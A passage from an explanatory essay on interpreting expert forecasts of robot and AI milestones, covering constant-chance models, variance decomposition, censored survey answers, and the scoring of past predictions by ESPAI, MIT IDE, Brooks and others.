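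Suppose 2036 arrives without a robot and she still believes in 7% a year. The chance that another t years pass without one, given that ten already have, is:

0.93^(10 + t) / 0.93^10 = 0.93^t

The ten years that have passed cancel out, so even odds are again about ten years away. The same is true after every year without a robot.

| Year | Chance, seen from 2026, that there is still no robot | Her 50% year if there is none |
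|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 100% | About 2036 |
| 2036 | 48% | About 2046 |
| 2046 | 23% | About 2056 |
| 2056 | 11% | About 2066 |

Even if 7% was exactly right all along, she has about one chance in nine of saying "ten years" in 2026, 2036 and 2046 and still having no robot in 2056. Among nine unrelated milestones with the same odds, an average of one would still be missing by then, and people would joke about that one.

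The model assumes that she learns nothing from the wait, though usually she should. Suppose that in 2026 she thinks the yearly chance is equally likely to be 7% or 1%. Her 50% year is then 22 years away. If there is still no robot by 2036, she should lower the probability she gives the 7% rate from 50% to 35%, because ten years without a robot are much more likely at 1%. Her 50% year should then be 33 years away. If she still says 22, she needs another reason for optimism, such as robots that have become visibly better at folding.

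The constant chance model suits a milestone that depends on one insight, which could come in any year. It is a poor fit for a milestone that depends on a long series of small improvements, because the remaining time should shrink as the work gets done. A roboticist who said ten years when robots could fold only towels, and says ten years again when they can fold everything except fitted sheets, would need to explain why the progress hasn't shortened the estimate.

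Armstrong and Sotala noticed that 15 predictions whose dates had already passed had waiting times spread much like those of the rest, and inferred that newer predictions probably share the same errors. The constant-chance model gives a reason to doubt that, because good forecasters in 1970 and 2010 should give similar waiting times if the yearly chance hasn't changed. The failed predictions also had to be fairly short-range, since someone who said in 1970 that AI would come in 2080 couldn't yet have been wrong in 2012.

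### What would show an error

Organisers can detect errors by looking at many milestones at once. Suppose a group gives even odds within ten years to each of twenty robot tasks. About ten should happen in time. If the odds were right and the tasks were independent, the chance of three or fewer happening would be about 1 in 800. The tasks aren't independent, since slow progress on robot hands would delay both laundry and dishes, so three or fewer would be weaker evidence of error than that figure suggests. It would still be far stronger evidence than a single predicted robot repeatedly failing to arrive.

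High-confidence forecasts are also easier to discredit. If a forecaster gives a milestone a 90% chance of arriving within ten years, and repeats the forecast when it hasn't arrived ten years later, the chance of both forecasts failing is only 1% by her own estimates. For a forecaster who says 50% both times, it is 25%. Press reports that leave out the probabilities make these two forecasters look alike.

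Some errors are visible before the predicted dates arrive. If respondents put the laundry robot at 2031 after reading about a five-year horizon and at 2040 after reading about a fifty-year one, at least one of those dates is wrong, whatever happens in robotics.

For the laundry test, the organisers could also ask for dates for intermediate steps. A respondent might expect a robot to fold thirty towels in an unfamiliar home by 2028, thirty T-shirts by 2030 and the full mixed basket by 2033. If robots manage neither towels nor T-shirts by 2031 and she still says the full basket is seven years away, she can't defend that answer by assuming the same chance of success each year, because she had forecast progress in stages.

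## Read the spread of the answers

Three roboticists give 2030, 2036 and 2042 as their 50% years for the ten-home laundry test. They may disagree about robots, for example about how soon someone will build a cheap hand that can feel the hem of a sheet. But the third may have thought the robot had to wash and dry the clothes too, or she may have meant to type 2032. Each roboticist is also uncertain, and has picked one year from a range they consider possible.

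The spread of forecasts can come from each forecaster's uncertainty, disagreement about the world, different readings of the question, or careless answers. Published ranges usually reflect at least two of these.

### Splitting the variance

The variance of a set of dates is the average squared distance from their mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. If each respondent gives a whole distribution over dates, the law of total variance splits the group's variance into two parts:

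total variance = average of the respondents' own variances + variance of the respondents' means

If T is the date and I is a respondent picked at random, then Var(T) = E[Var(T | I)] + Var(E[T | I]). The first term measures respondents' average uncertainty about the date, and the second measures disagreement between respondents.

Here are some invented numbers for the three roboticists. Their distributions are symmetrical, so each person's mean is also her 50% year.

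| Respondent | Mean | Standard deviation | Own variance | Squared distance from 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2030 | 2 years | 4 | 36 |
| Second | 2036 | 4 years | 16 | 0 |
| Third | 2042 | 4 years | 16 | 36 |
| Average | 2036 | | 12 | 24 |

The total variance is 12 + 24 = 36, which gives a standard deviation of six years. One third of the variance comes from uncertainty and two thirds from disagreement.

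In a second group, all three roboticists answer 2036 with a standard deviation of six years. Both groups have a median of 2036 and a total variance of 36, but in the second all the variance comes from each roboticist's own uncertainty. A reader should draw opposite conclusions from the two groups. In the first, one roboticist gives almost no chance to a robot arriving as late as 2042, which is the third one's best guess. At least one of them is badly wrong, and they might find out who by comparing reasons. In the second group, the roboticists agree. They all think there is roughly one chance in three that the date falls outside 2030–2042, and asking a hundred more people like them wouldn't narrow that range. If the organisers had asked only for 50% years, this group would have looked unanimous, and a newspaper could have reported 2036 as a firm consensus.

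The formula has no separate terms for misreadings and carelessness, so it mostly counts them as disagreement. If the third roboticist did include the washing, and would otherwise have answered 2036, correcting her answer cuts the disagreement term from 24 to 8, so two thirds of the apparent disagreement came from how she read the question.

A careless answer can distort the variance far more, because the formula squares each distance from the average. If a fourth roboticist types 2306 instead of 2036, the variance of the means jumps from 24 to nearly 13,700. Organisers should set the rules for removing answers before they see any, or they may be tempted to delete the late dates and keep equally careless early ones. They can also ask the same people the same question a few weeks later. If little has happened in robotics, the changes give a rough measure of how noisy the answers are.

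### Seventeen people who answered "later or never"

On 8 March 2017, MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy (IDE) surveyed attendees at its AI conference. MIT IDE's *Survey Gives Shape to the Future of AI* (2017) reports that the attendees included researchers and chief executives, and that 140 of them replied. Aeppel (2017), in *AI & Machine Learning Disruption Timeline Conference*, calls the survey "informal". One question asked when robots would be technically able to beat a ranked tennis player. MIT IDE's *AI & Machine Learning Disruption Timeline Survey Results* gives a median of 2028, a mean of 2030 and a standard deviation of eight years. Another 17 people chose "later/never".

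Those 17 answers are censored, meaning that they give a bound but no year. MIT IDE's medians cover only people who named a date, as another question in the survey shows. When asked by what year AI would raise the median income of American workers by 15%, 71 of the 140 respondents chose "later/never", yet the reported median is 2030. If MIT IDE had counted those 71 as late answers, they would have made up more than half of the total, and the median would have been "later/never" instead of a year.

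For tennis, that leaves 123 people, and the median is the 62nd answer, counting from the earliest. Putting the other 17 back at the late end makes 140 answers, with the median between the 70th and the 71st. If the dated answers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of eight years, about six of them fall in each year near the middle. Moving up eight or nine answers therefore shifts the median about a year and a half later, to 2029 or 2030.

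That correction is small because only 12% of the respondents declined to give a date. For the income question, the same correction changes the median from 2030 to "later or never". The standard deviation can also mislead. The dates given for the income question have a standard deviation of six years, and only two of the sixteen questions had a smaller one, so the question looks like one of the least disputed even though half the group declined to give a date.

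MIT IDE reports that the greatest disagreement was about events expected further in the future. The answers support this when the spread is measured in years. The standard deviation was eight years for machines performing most surgery in the US and five for reliable real-time translation. But the mean answer put surgery 19 years away and translation seven, so the spread was about 40% of the expected wait for surgery and about 70% for translation. A distant milestone leaves more room for dates to differ, so readers should look at both measures before deciding which milestone people disagree about more.

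### Why the mean was 2081 and the median 2040

Some surveys let respondents choose almost any year. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom surveyed 170 people in 2012–13 about machines that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Respondents could pick any year from 2012 to 5000, or tick "never".

| Chance that such machines exist | Median | Mean | Standard deviation | "Never" |
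|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2022 | 2036 | 59 years | 2 people |
| 50% | 2040 | 2081 | 153 years | 7 people |
| 90% | 2075 | 2183 | 396 years | 28 people |

The standard deviations measure how much people's answers differed, not how unsure each person was. An answer could fall at most 28 years before the median 50% year of 2040, but almost 3,000 years after it. Outliers can therefore only be late, which is how Müller and Bostrom explain why the mean always exceeds the median. If just seven of the 163 people who gave a 50% year changed their answer from 2040 to 3000, the mean would rise by 41 years, the whole gap between the median of 2040 and the mean of 2081.

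With data like these, the usual range of the mean plus or minus one standard deviation starts in 1928. MIT IDE's interval for the tennis robot has a milder version of the same fault. It covers two standard deviations either side of the mean, from 2014 to 2046, so it starts three years before the survey.

Choosing the mean or the median can reverse a comparison between groups. One of the four groups Müller and Bostrom surveyed was made up of 29 of the most cited authors in AI. Their median 50% year was 2050, tied for the latest of the four, but their mean was 2072, the earliest. A journalist could use the same table to describe the most cited researchers as either the most cautious or the most optimistic.

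Quantiles avoid most of this. The 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles depend on the order of the answers, so it makes no difference whether the latest person writes 2200 or 5000. They can also count "never" as later than any year, whereas a mean has to leave it out. Müller and Bostrom left "never" out of their medians too. Including it would hardly change the median for the 50% year, since only seven people chose it. For the 90% year, 28 people chose it, and including them would move the median to about the 60th percentile of the dated answers, somewhere after 2075.

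### Between 1% and 60%

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 ESPAI answers for AI Impacts. Among respondents who named years, the median wait for a 50% chance of automating all occupations was 70 years, but the mean was about 784,000 years.

He therefore used medians and percentiles. He combined the answers about all tasks and all occupations with equal weight, and looked at the probability each respondent's curve implied for a given year. The median expert gave a 20% chance that full automation would be feasible by 2048. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 1% or less, and another quarter put it at 60% or more. For 2103, the median was 80%, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 25% to 100%.

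Some of this range comes from the questions, because Adamczewski pooled people who had seen different wordings and the two answer formats. He accepts that purists might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" instead of saying that the experts disagree. But people who read the same words also gave very different answers. When asked for the chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 40 years, about 15% answered 10% or less, and about 15% answered 95% or more. They may have imagined different things, but differences in wording can't explain the gap between them.

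For all occupations, the probabilities for 2080 and 2100 form two clusters, one near zero and one near 100%. A median between two such clusters can be a probability that hardly anyone gave. Readers would see the split in a chart of the answers, but not in a single headline number.

Earlier ESPAI charts included a shaded band marked 95%, which shows how much the average curve might move if the organisers drew another sample. With hundreds of respondents the band is narrow, and it is easily mistaken for the range of opinion. Adamczewski notes that a band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the entire chart. MIT IDE labels its tennis interval "95% CI", but that interval describes the spread of the answers, so it isn't comparable to the ESPAI band.

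He advises organisers to show the middle half of the individual curves rather than reduce the result to the year with a 50% chance. If there is room for only one sentence, he would report a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. That is better than a single year, but it describes only the median expert's uncertainty. A quarter of the experts gave more than a 60% chance by 2048, so a report with room for a second sentence should use it to describe the disagreement.

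### How much is uncertainty and how much is disagreement

The LEAP panel's forecasts split about evenly between the two. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found a very different split among economists. Each economist gave a 10th, 50th and 90th percentile for quantities such as annual GDP growth. The researchers then fitted a distribution to each person's answers and decomposed the variance.

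| Economists' forecast | Individual uncertainty | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, 2030 | 84% | 16% |
| GDP growth, 2050 | 80% | 20% |
| Share of adults in the labour force, 2030 | 88% | 12% |
| Share of adults in the labour force, 2050 | 60% | 40% |

These forecasts are for a quantity in a fixed year rather than a date, but the formula is the same. The split depends on the question. Economists have decades of growth figures, and the survey displayed them prominently. The researchers think this may have pulled the answers towards the historical record. Nobody has a comparable record for household robots, so a survey about them would need its own decomposition.

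Karger and colleagues also split the disagreement by cause. They asked for a second set of forecasts that assumed rapid AI progress by 2030, and for the probability of that progress. For GDP growth in 2030, disagreement about how fast AI will advance accounted for 0.3% of the total variance, and disagreement about what growth would follow accounted for 16.1%. Someone running a laundry survey could use the same method by asking for a second date that assumes a cheap, durable hand with a good sense of touch goes on sale in 2030. If the second dates are much closer together than the first, the respondents disagree mainly about when such a hand will be available.

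Like LEAP's, this study's scenarios bundled robots with other fields, so two economists who both imagined rapid progress may have pictured very different robots. Karger and colleagues think this had little effect, because respondents who departed from the scenarios mostly did so in the same way, imagining faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics.

They also removed between 11% and 21% of the economists' distributions, depending on the question, because a person's overall forecast was inconsistent with their rapid-progress forecast. Some of these people may have answered carelessly, and in other cases the fitted curve may have matched the answers poorly. An overall range that was too narrow could fail the check, so removing these answers may have made individual uncertainty look slightly more important than it was.

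### Ten years or fifty

The variance can show that two people disagree, but readers need their reasons to see what they disagree about. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debate when AI will be self-sufficient, meaning that AI systems and their machines could maintain themselves and keep growing in number if every human died. Cotra, who works at the AI-testing organisation METR, thinks this is more likely than not to happen within ten years. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he sees a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

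These answers differ by more than each forecaster's own uncertainty can explain. Cotra gives more than a 50% chance to a decade that Lee gives less than 10%. They agreed on the definition before giving their numbers, so most of the gap is probably a disagreement about the world.

Cotra thinks humanoids do little useful work today mainly because their software is weak. She expects companies to train AI on physical tasks wherever that is profitable, and expects AI to get better at learning unfamiliar ones. Lee thinks the bodies are also far from good enough, because robot hands lack a human's touch and precision and the machines wear out too quickly. Even after someone builds a prototype with all the necessary abilities, he would allow ten to twenty years to produce hundreds of millions of cheap, repairable robots. He is drawing partly on his own mistake six years earlier, when he wrote that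 pavement delivery robots from the company Starship seemed about to appear everywhere, which they still haven't.

Cotra's ten-year forecast also allows for a route without humanoids, in which very capable AI invents tiny self-replicating machines based on biology. Lee thinks a new technology of that kind could take decades. Because Cotra's forecast includes this route, quoting it as a forecast for humanoid robots misrepresents it.

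Cotra and Lee also describe what would change their minds. If general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next couple of years, Cotra would move her date for the robot route later. If the number of cheap, reliable humanoids grew quickly, Lee would move his earlier, even if their hands were still poor. News of a chip factory with many specialised machines and almost no workers might change only Cotra's date, because Lee expects such machines to do 95–99% of many jobs while people remain essential for the rest. Survey organisers could collect similar information by asking each respondent which development in the next three years would move their date by at least five years.

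### A vote on humanoids and jobs

At IROS 2025, a robotics conference in China, a panel debated whether humanoid robots would replace most human workers by 2050. About 80% of the 3,000 attendees voted no before the debate and 90% afterwards, according to *Are Humanoid Robots the End of Human Work?*, Nautilus' interview with the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg.

A yes-or-no vote can't separate uncertainty from disagreement. The first result could have come from 3,000 people who all put the chance between 30% and 55%, with a fifth of them just above 50%. It could also have come from 2,400 people who were sure it wouldn't happen and 600 who were sure it would.

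The people who voted no also had different reasons. Goldberg argued that robots can do backflips but can't tie a shoelace or chop vegetables. Andra Keay of the industry group Silicon Valley Robotics argued that American unemployment had stayed roughly constant as the car, the computer and the internet arrived. Her argument could hold even if robots became as dexterous as people, because new jobs might replace the old ones. Goldberg thinks her argument in particular raised the no vote from 80% to 90%. If he is right, the roboticists moved closer together on economics, and the change isn't evidence that they expect good robot hands any later. Galileo's *I robot umanoidi non ci possono rubare, ancora, il lavoro* reports that about 90% of researchers don't expect humanoids to replace human workers by 2050, but the 80% better reflects what the audience believed on arrival.

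According to the Peruvian newspaper Gestión, some panellists questioned whether humanoids should imitate human abilities at all, and predicted that robots with AI would eventually take over most work. A person who expects wheeled machines and fixed arms to do that work could vote no on humanoids while expecting more automation than someone who voted yes. Organisers can identify such cases by adding the option "I disagree with an assumption in the question" and a box for the reason.

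### What a wide spread changes

When informed people give dates decades apart, many of them must be far from the truth, and the median date may be too. A wide spread therefore makes the median less reliable, but it isn't a reason to expect the robot earlier or later than the median date.

A simple weighting rule shows why. Suppose a reader's own guess has a standard deviation of six years, and a survey has a median of 2036. If she thinks the survey's typical error is three years, she should give the survey a weight of 36 / (36 + 9), or 80%. If she thinks the error is twelve years, the weight falls to 36 / (36 + 144), or 20%.

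| Her own guess | After a survey she trusts to 3 years | After a survey she trusts to 12 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2046 | 2038 | 2044 |
| 2031 | 2035 | 2032 |

If they trust the survey less, the first reader ends up with a later date and the second with an earlier one, because each stays closer to what she already believed. Each has to estimate the survey's error herself. The spread of the answers doesn't measure it, since respondents who all watched the same impressive video could agree closely and all be wrong.

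For the laundry test, a published result might read:

Half of the 120 roboticists gave a year between 2031 and 2047 as the date by which they saw a 50% chance, with a median of 2036. Nine answered "never", and we counted them as later than any year. The typical respondent saw a 10% chance by 2029 and a 90% chance by 2055. We removed four answers under rules we had set in advance. Most respondents with dates after 2045 doubted that robot hands would become cheap and durable enough.

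## Compare earlier forecasts with what happened

People may disagree about whether the roboticists who forecast the laundry robot for 2036 were right. By then, one company may have a robot that passes in eight homes out of ten, and another may claim ten out of ten in a test it ran itself. The organisers can prevent most of this disagreement by writing down, before anyone answers, who will judge the forecasts, on what date and from what evidence.

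### How to score a dated forecast

Anyone judging a forecast has to compare the wording of the question with what the machine did, and a headline may hide the difference. The 2016 ESPAI milestones included beating the best human players at the video game StarCraft 2. According to *Forecasting AI Progress*, DeepMind's program AlphaStar beat top players and ranked in the top 0.15% on the game's European server. The milestone was still open, because roughly a thousand people ranked as high and AlphaStar hadn't beaten the very best of them, but a newspaper could fairly have reported that AI had beaten top players.

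The 2019 survey behind *Forecasting AI Progress* reused many of the milestones but replaced "feasible", which is hard to check if no lab tries, with "achieved and made public". A judge can check the new wording by looking for an announcement, but the date now depends on whether anyone attempts the task. In 2016, respondents gave even odds that a program would beat the best people at new levels of the game Angry Birds by 2020. No program had done so by 2022, perhaps because the task was harder than they thought, or perhaps because no large lab had put any effort into it.

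The next step is to add up the milestones' probabilities of being met by the check date, which gives the number that should have been met. For twenty milestones at 50% each, that number is ten, and someone who expects all twenty has misread the medians as deadlines. Grace and colleagues report that in 2016 the combined forecasts gave 20 of 32 milestones at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. Those ten years ended in mid-2026. Most of the 20 had medians shorter than ten years, so rather more than half of them should have been feasible by then if the forecasts were good.

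A fair comparison includes the milestones that nobody has met. The 2016 respondents had expected 3.92 successes by January 2022 and got two, which makes them slightly too optimistic. The 2019 respondents had expected 1.65 and got one. Neither gap is large enough to rule out chance. Counting only the two milestones that AI had met would make the 2016 respondents look far too pessimistic. AI won at poker in July 2019 and beat professional testers at Atari games in March 2020, while *Forecasting AI Progress* calculates that the respondents had put even odds on poker by mid-2021 and on Atari by late 2033. Most of the 2016 milestones had 50% dates after January 2022, so any of those that AI had already met were bound to be early.

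The Brier score takes into account whether a forecaster knew which milestones would come first, which a count of successes doesn't. It is the average squared gap between each probability and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. Suppose robots meet ten of twenty milestones. One forecaster gave every milestone 50%, and another gave 90% to the ten that robots met and 10% to the rest. Both expected ten successes, but the first scores 0.25 and the second 0.01.

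Scoring at several dates also reduces the effect of near misses. If a robot passes the laundry test in January 2037, a forecast of "by the end of 2036" is wrong by a few weeks. If the organisers have each respondent's whole curve, they can score it at the end of 2031, 2036 and 2041, and a few weeks' delay will affect only one of the three results.

### Why twenty milestones may be worth three

Robot milestones tend to succeed or fail together, because many of them depend on the same robot hands, training data and investors. Suppose a decade is equally likely to be good or bad, and each milestone has an 80% chance of being met in a good decade and a 20% chance in a bad one. Before the decade starts, each milestone has a 50% chance, as in the independent case.

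| Twenty milestones at 50% each | Independent | Good or bad decade |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number met | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of three or fewer | About 1 in 800 | About 1 in 5 |
| Equivalent number of independent tests | 20 | 2.6 |

With shared causes, three successes out of twenty would mostly suggest that the decade was a bad one.

The last row comes from the formula n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of milestones and ρ is the correlation between any two of them, which is 0.36 in this example. Adding more milestones hardly helps, because a hundred would be equivalent to only 2.7 independent tests, and no number would be equivalent to more than 2.8. A survey writer gains more by choosing milestones delayed by different obstacles, or by repeating the survey in another decade.

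### Laundry, LEGO and the race

Grace and colleagues give the 2016 medians for the three physical tasks as 5.6 years for laundry, 8.4 for LEGO and 11.8 for the road race. *Forecasting AI Progress* recalculated two of them by a different method:

| Milestone | 2016 answers, probabilities averaged | 2016 answers, median curve | 2019 answers, probabilities averaged | 2019 answers, median curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
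| Fold laundry | Early 2022 | Early 2024 | Late 2025 | Early 2026 |
| Assemble any LEGO set | Late 2024 | 2035 | Late 2026 | 2028 |
| Win a 5 km city race on two legs | Early 2028 | Not recalculated | Not asked | Not asked |

The first two columns use the same answers about LEGO, but their dates differ by more than ten years because they combine the answers differently. Grace and colleagues averaged everyone's probabilities for each year. The newer method takes the two numbers that define each respondent's gamma curve, its shape and scale, and builds one curve from the median of each. *Forecasting AI Progress* prefers the newer method because there is evidence that it forecasts better and because extreme answers affect it less.

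It can also produce a curve that hardly anyone holds. The average wait under a gamma curve is the shape multiplied by the scale, so three invented respondents with shapes of 1, 10 and 8 and scales of 10, 1 and 8 would have average waits of 10, 10 and 64 years. The median shape and median scale are both 8, which gives the combined curve an average wait of 64 years, although two of the three respondents said 10. Something similar may have happened with LEGO.

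Whether respondents became more or less optimistic about LEGO depends on the method. Between 2016 and 2019, the forecast date moved about two years later by one method and about seven years earlier by the other.

#### Laundry

The laundry milestone is past its 50% date by either method, but it was probably still unmet in early 2026. Robots already fold clothes in laundromats, but the milestone requires folding "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee". The robots in Epoch AI's February 2026 assessment took about five times as long as a person to fold a towel. A strict judge could still argue that the task is feasible because a leading lab could close that gap within a year if it chose to, but nobody has shown this.

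This forecast missed, but not badly. The averaged 2016 curve didn't reach 75% until late 2030, which implied roughly a one-in-three chance that robots would still be failing in 2026.

The size of the forecasting error again depends on the answer format. Respondents who named years gave a 90% chance that robots could do the task within ten years, while those who gave probabilities put it at 55%. If robots couldn't do it by mid-2026, the first forecast has a Brier score of 0.81 and the second 0.30.

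#### LEGO

A robot that builds one set on camera would meet the headline, but the full question requires it to be able to build "any LEGO set", given the pieces and instructions, with hardware that isn't specialised for the job. In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters didn't expect robots to match a kindergartner at LEGO until March 2027, and that is much easier than assembling any set on sale. So robots had very likely not reached the milestone by the end of 2025. It was then about a year overdue by the original averaging method, but it isn't due until 2035 by the other, so anyone calling the forecast a failure has to justify using the original method.

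#### The road race

The forecast date for ESPAI's 5-kilometre race is early 2028, so until then only an early success could prove the forecast wrong. The humanoid road races of 2025 and 2026 are the obvious place to look for one, but here too a headline can mislead. The fastest men run 5 kilometres on the road in just under 13 minutes and a half marathon in about 57. A humanoid that finished a half marathon in 56 minutes would be faster than any person at that distance, but its average pace of 13 minutes 16 seconds per 5 kilometres would be too slow to win ESPAI's race. A half-marathon time of about 54 minutes or less would show that it was fast enough.

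The judge would then have to decide things the question doesn't mention, such as whether the robot may use a separate lane or have its battery changed on the way. The judge should probably disqualify a robot that an engineer steers by remote control, since the survey asked about AI.

### Did the same people move their dates?

Two waves of a survey may give different dates simply because different people answered. The 2019 survey allows a partial check, because its organisers also wrote to all 352 people who had answered in 2016 and asked each about the same milestones as before. Of these, 84 replied, and the organisers could match the milestone forecasts of 41.

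Only five of them dated laundry and four dated LEGO:

| Same respondents | Method | 2016 date | 2019 date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laundry (5 people) | Probabilities averaged | Late 2021 | Late 2026 |
| Laundry (5 people) | Median curve | 2024 | 2029 |
| LEGO (4 people) | Probabilities averaged | 2027 | 2027 |
| LEGO (4 people) | Median curve | 2035 | 2029 |

The forecast date for laundry moved about five years later by both methods, while a little over three years passed. Three of the five gave years, and in both 2016 and 2019 they put a 50% chance an average of 5.7 years away. The other two gave probabilities for the next ten years, which fell from 30% and 90% in 2016 to 10% and 50% in 2019.

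One LEGO respondent answered "0 years" in 2016, meaning that a leading lab already had an even chance of being able to build a robot for any set. Three years later, none of the four gave an answer below five years. That person must have changed their mind, or decided that a lab able to do it would not actually do it for years.

The changes in wording make most of these shifts hard to interpret. "Achieved and made public" is a stricter test than "feasible", so the dates should move later even if nobody's view of robots has changed. *Forecasting AI Progress* reasons that if a date moves earlier despite the stricter test, beliefs must have changed. That inference holds for most milestones but not for LEGO, because the 2019 version allowed "specialized robotics hardware" and the 2016 version did not. A machine built only to assemble LEGO would count in 2019, which should make the predicted date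 earlier.

Across all the milestones, the recontacted people who named years predicted longer waits in 2019 than in 2016. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in 24. But the stricter wording could easily explain it, and most of these milestones don't involve robots.

New respondents in 2019 also put laundry further off. By the averaging method, their date was late 2025, about six years away, compared with 5.6 years in 2016. In the 2023 wave, the combined forecast gave only an even chance by 2033. An unchanged wait doesn't prove bad forecasting, as the example of a constant 7% yearly chance showed, but here the respondents had seen several years of robot videos and still didn't predict a shorter wait.

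These surveys can't identify the best forecasters either. Each respondent dated only about three milestones, so a good score could easily be luck.

### A roboticist who marks his own forecasts

On 1 January 2018, Rodney Brooks published dated predictions about robots, self-driving cars and space travel. He has scored them every January since and plans to continue until 2050. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, explains that "NET" means an event will happen no earlier than a given year and "BY" means it will happen by that year. For two robots, he gave separate dates for the laboratory demonstration and the product.

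| Robot | Demonstration | Deployment | What Brooks reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets around almost any US home, with its steps and clutter | NET 2026 | Expensive product NET 2030, affordable one NET 2035 | No demonstration of a home robot that copes with even one step |
| Carries a package from the van to inside the front door | NET 2025 | NET 2028 | No demonstration, and perhaps none this decade |
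| Gives elderly people physical help with several tasks | No date | NET 2028 | No reliable demonstration of even one task |
| Has dexterous hands that are generally available | No date | NET 2030, BY 2040 | Very slow progress on hands with fingers, but much better suction grippers |

The separate dates show how long Brooks expects home robots to take to get from the laboratory to the shop. He allowed four years from the first demonstration of a home robot to an expensive product, and nine to an affordable one. If he keeps those gaps and the demonstration comes in 2029, an affordable robot would arrive no earlier than 2038.

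Brooks judged that his predictions held up well but that he was "a little too optimistic" overall. His marks can't show this for robots, because a NET ("no earlier than") date is wrong only if the robot arrives before it. "NET 2028" is correct whether the delivery robot arrives in 2029 or 2090, and writing "NET 2100" for every robot would have earned the same perfect score. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, published later in 2026, Brooks marked both of his NET 2028 robot predictions correct eighteen months early, and added that a robot to help the elderly was much further away.

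Only the robot with dexterous hands has a latest date on his list, so it is the only one that could prove him wrong by arriving late. He still seems to treat the other dates as estimates of when the robots will arrive. He wrote that his product dates for the home robot were "in real danger" because nobody had demonstrated one, although both are earliest dates and would still be correct if the robot came late.

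His predictions with both an earliest and a latest date are more informative. He expected the next big thing in AI after deep learning between 2023 and 2027, and he counts large language models in 2023 as a correct prediction, helped by some luck. He also expected space companies to be flying tourists on short trips more than once a week sometime between 2022 and 2026. They aren't, and he marked that prediction as too optimistic.

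Brooks is also the only judge, and he has founded several robot companies. He doesn't count small four-legged robots as home robots, because he considers them unsafe around children, and he dismisses the homes in humanoid videos as "movie sets". Another judge might accept some of the demonstrations he rejects. However, he has also loosened a rule to his own disadvantage. He had predicted that driverless taxis, meaning cars that operate without any human help, would not be running in 50 of the biggest US cities before 2028. He decided to count Waymo's cars even after learning that remote staff assist them. He still expects to be right, because Waymo served five major cities in 2025.

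Hans Moravec, the roboticist who predicted human-level robots within 40 years, also forecast capable mobile robots by 2010. Whether he was right depends on what "capable" means. Robot vacuums were on sale well before 2010, and a company that Brooks co-founded has now put 55 million cleaning robots into homes. If a capable robot must also climb a step and get around household clutter, Brooks's scorecard implies that Moravec's forecast is sixteen years late.

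### A roboticist whose dates were too late

Benjie Holson, who devised the household tests for humanoids, by contrast underestimated how quickly robots would improve. Robots with simple grippers beat his challenge within months, and he cut his estimate for home robots from at least fifteen years to at least six.

Holson's two forecasts need separate scores. He was wrong about the tests, since robots passed them. It is too early to know whether he was wrong about home robots, because "at least fifteen years" is a lower bound, like Brooks's NET dates, and fails only if the robot arrives sooner. His new bound of six years may prove just as correct and more useful, or it may be an overreaction to a good set of videos.

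His experience is also relevant to one of Brooks's newer predictions, that the dexterity of deployed robots will remain "pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". If a simple gripper can turn a key, robots may not need good hands for everything that people do with theirs. Brooks could therefore be right about hands even if robots do chores sooner than some people infer from his prediction. Tasks differ in how much they depend on touch: folding a T-shirt may not need much, but helping someone out of the bath does.

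LEAP's experts also underestimated progress on a coding benchmark, and AI reached the poker and Atari milestones before the 2016 respondents' 50% dates. All three are software tasks, so they are weak evidence that robots will reach milestones earlier than forecast.

### Do robotics forecasts err in one direction?

The forecasts above were mostly optimistic. ESPAI's dates for laundry and LEGO were too early by the original method, as were Moravec's on the stricter reading, and Brooks considers his own dates too early. Only Holson's were too late. If errors in either direction were equally likely, at least four out of five would fall on the same side three times in eight. Without LEGO, whose date depends on the averaging method, at least three out of four would do so five times in eight.

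Even those odds assume the cases are independent, but laundry and LEGO came from the same survey and both require a robot to handle small or floppy objects. The sample is also far from random. People remember Moravec because he was famous and bold, and reporters covered Holson's challenge because the robots won so quickly. Hundreds of roboticists have probably given dates that nobody wrote down or checked.

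A proper test would need far more milestones. Suppose robots meet only 30% of the milestones to which forecasters give a 50% chance. Researchers would need about 47 independent milestones whose dates have passed to have an 80% chance of detecting that. ESPAI has three physical tasks from 2016, and one isn't due yet. The record is too small to establish that roboticists are usually too optimistic, so someone who adds five years to every published date "because roboticists are always early" is relying on a few anecdotes.

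Researchers could learn something sooner by comparing forecasters with a simple rule. Grace and colleagues cite a long-term study of political forecasts in which experts did worse than crude statistical extrapolation. For robots, the rule might be that speed at each task keeps improving at the rate of the past three years. If roboticists can't beat that rule over a few dozen tasks, a survey writer could use the rule instead of a survey. A good or bad decade for robotics would affect both sets of forecasts, so shared causes would distort this comparison less than they distort a simple count of successes.

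For the laundry test, the organisers could publish this with the forecast:

Three judges with no stake in a robot company will decide whether a robot able to pass the test exists at the end of 2031, 2036 and 2041. They will rely on independent tests and publish their reasons. If they can't agree, the milestone stays open. At each date we will report the average probability respondents gave and the Brier score, separately for the two answer formats. We will do the same for nine other milestones, including carrying a full basket upstairs, plugging in a cable behind a desk and weeding a garden.
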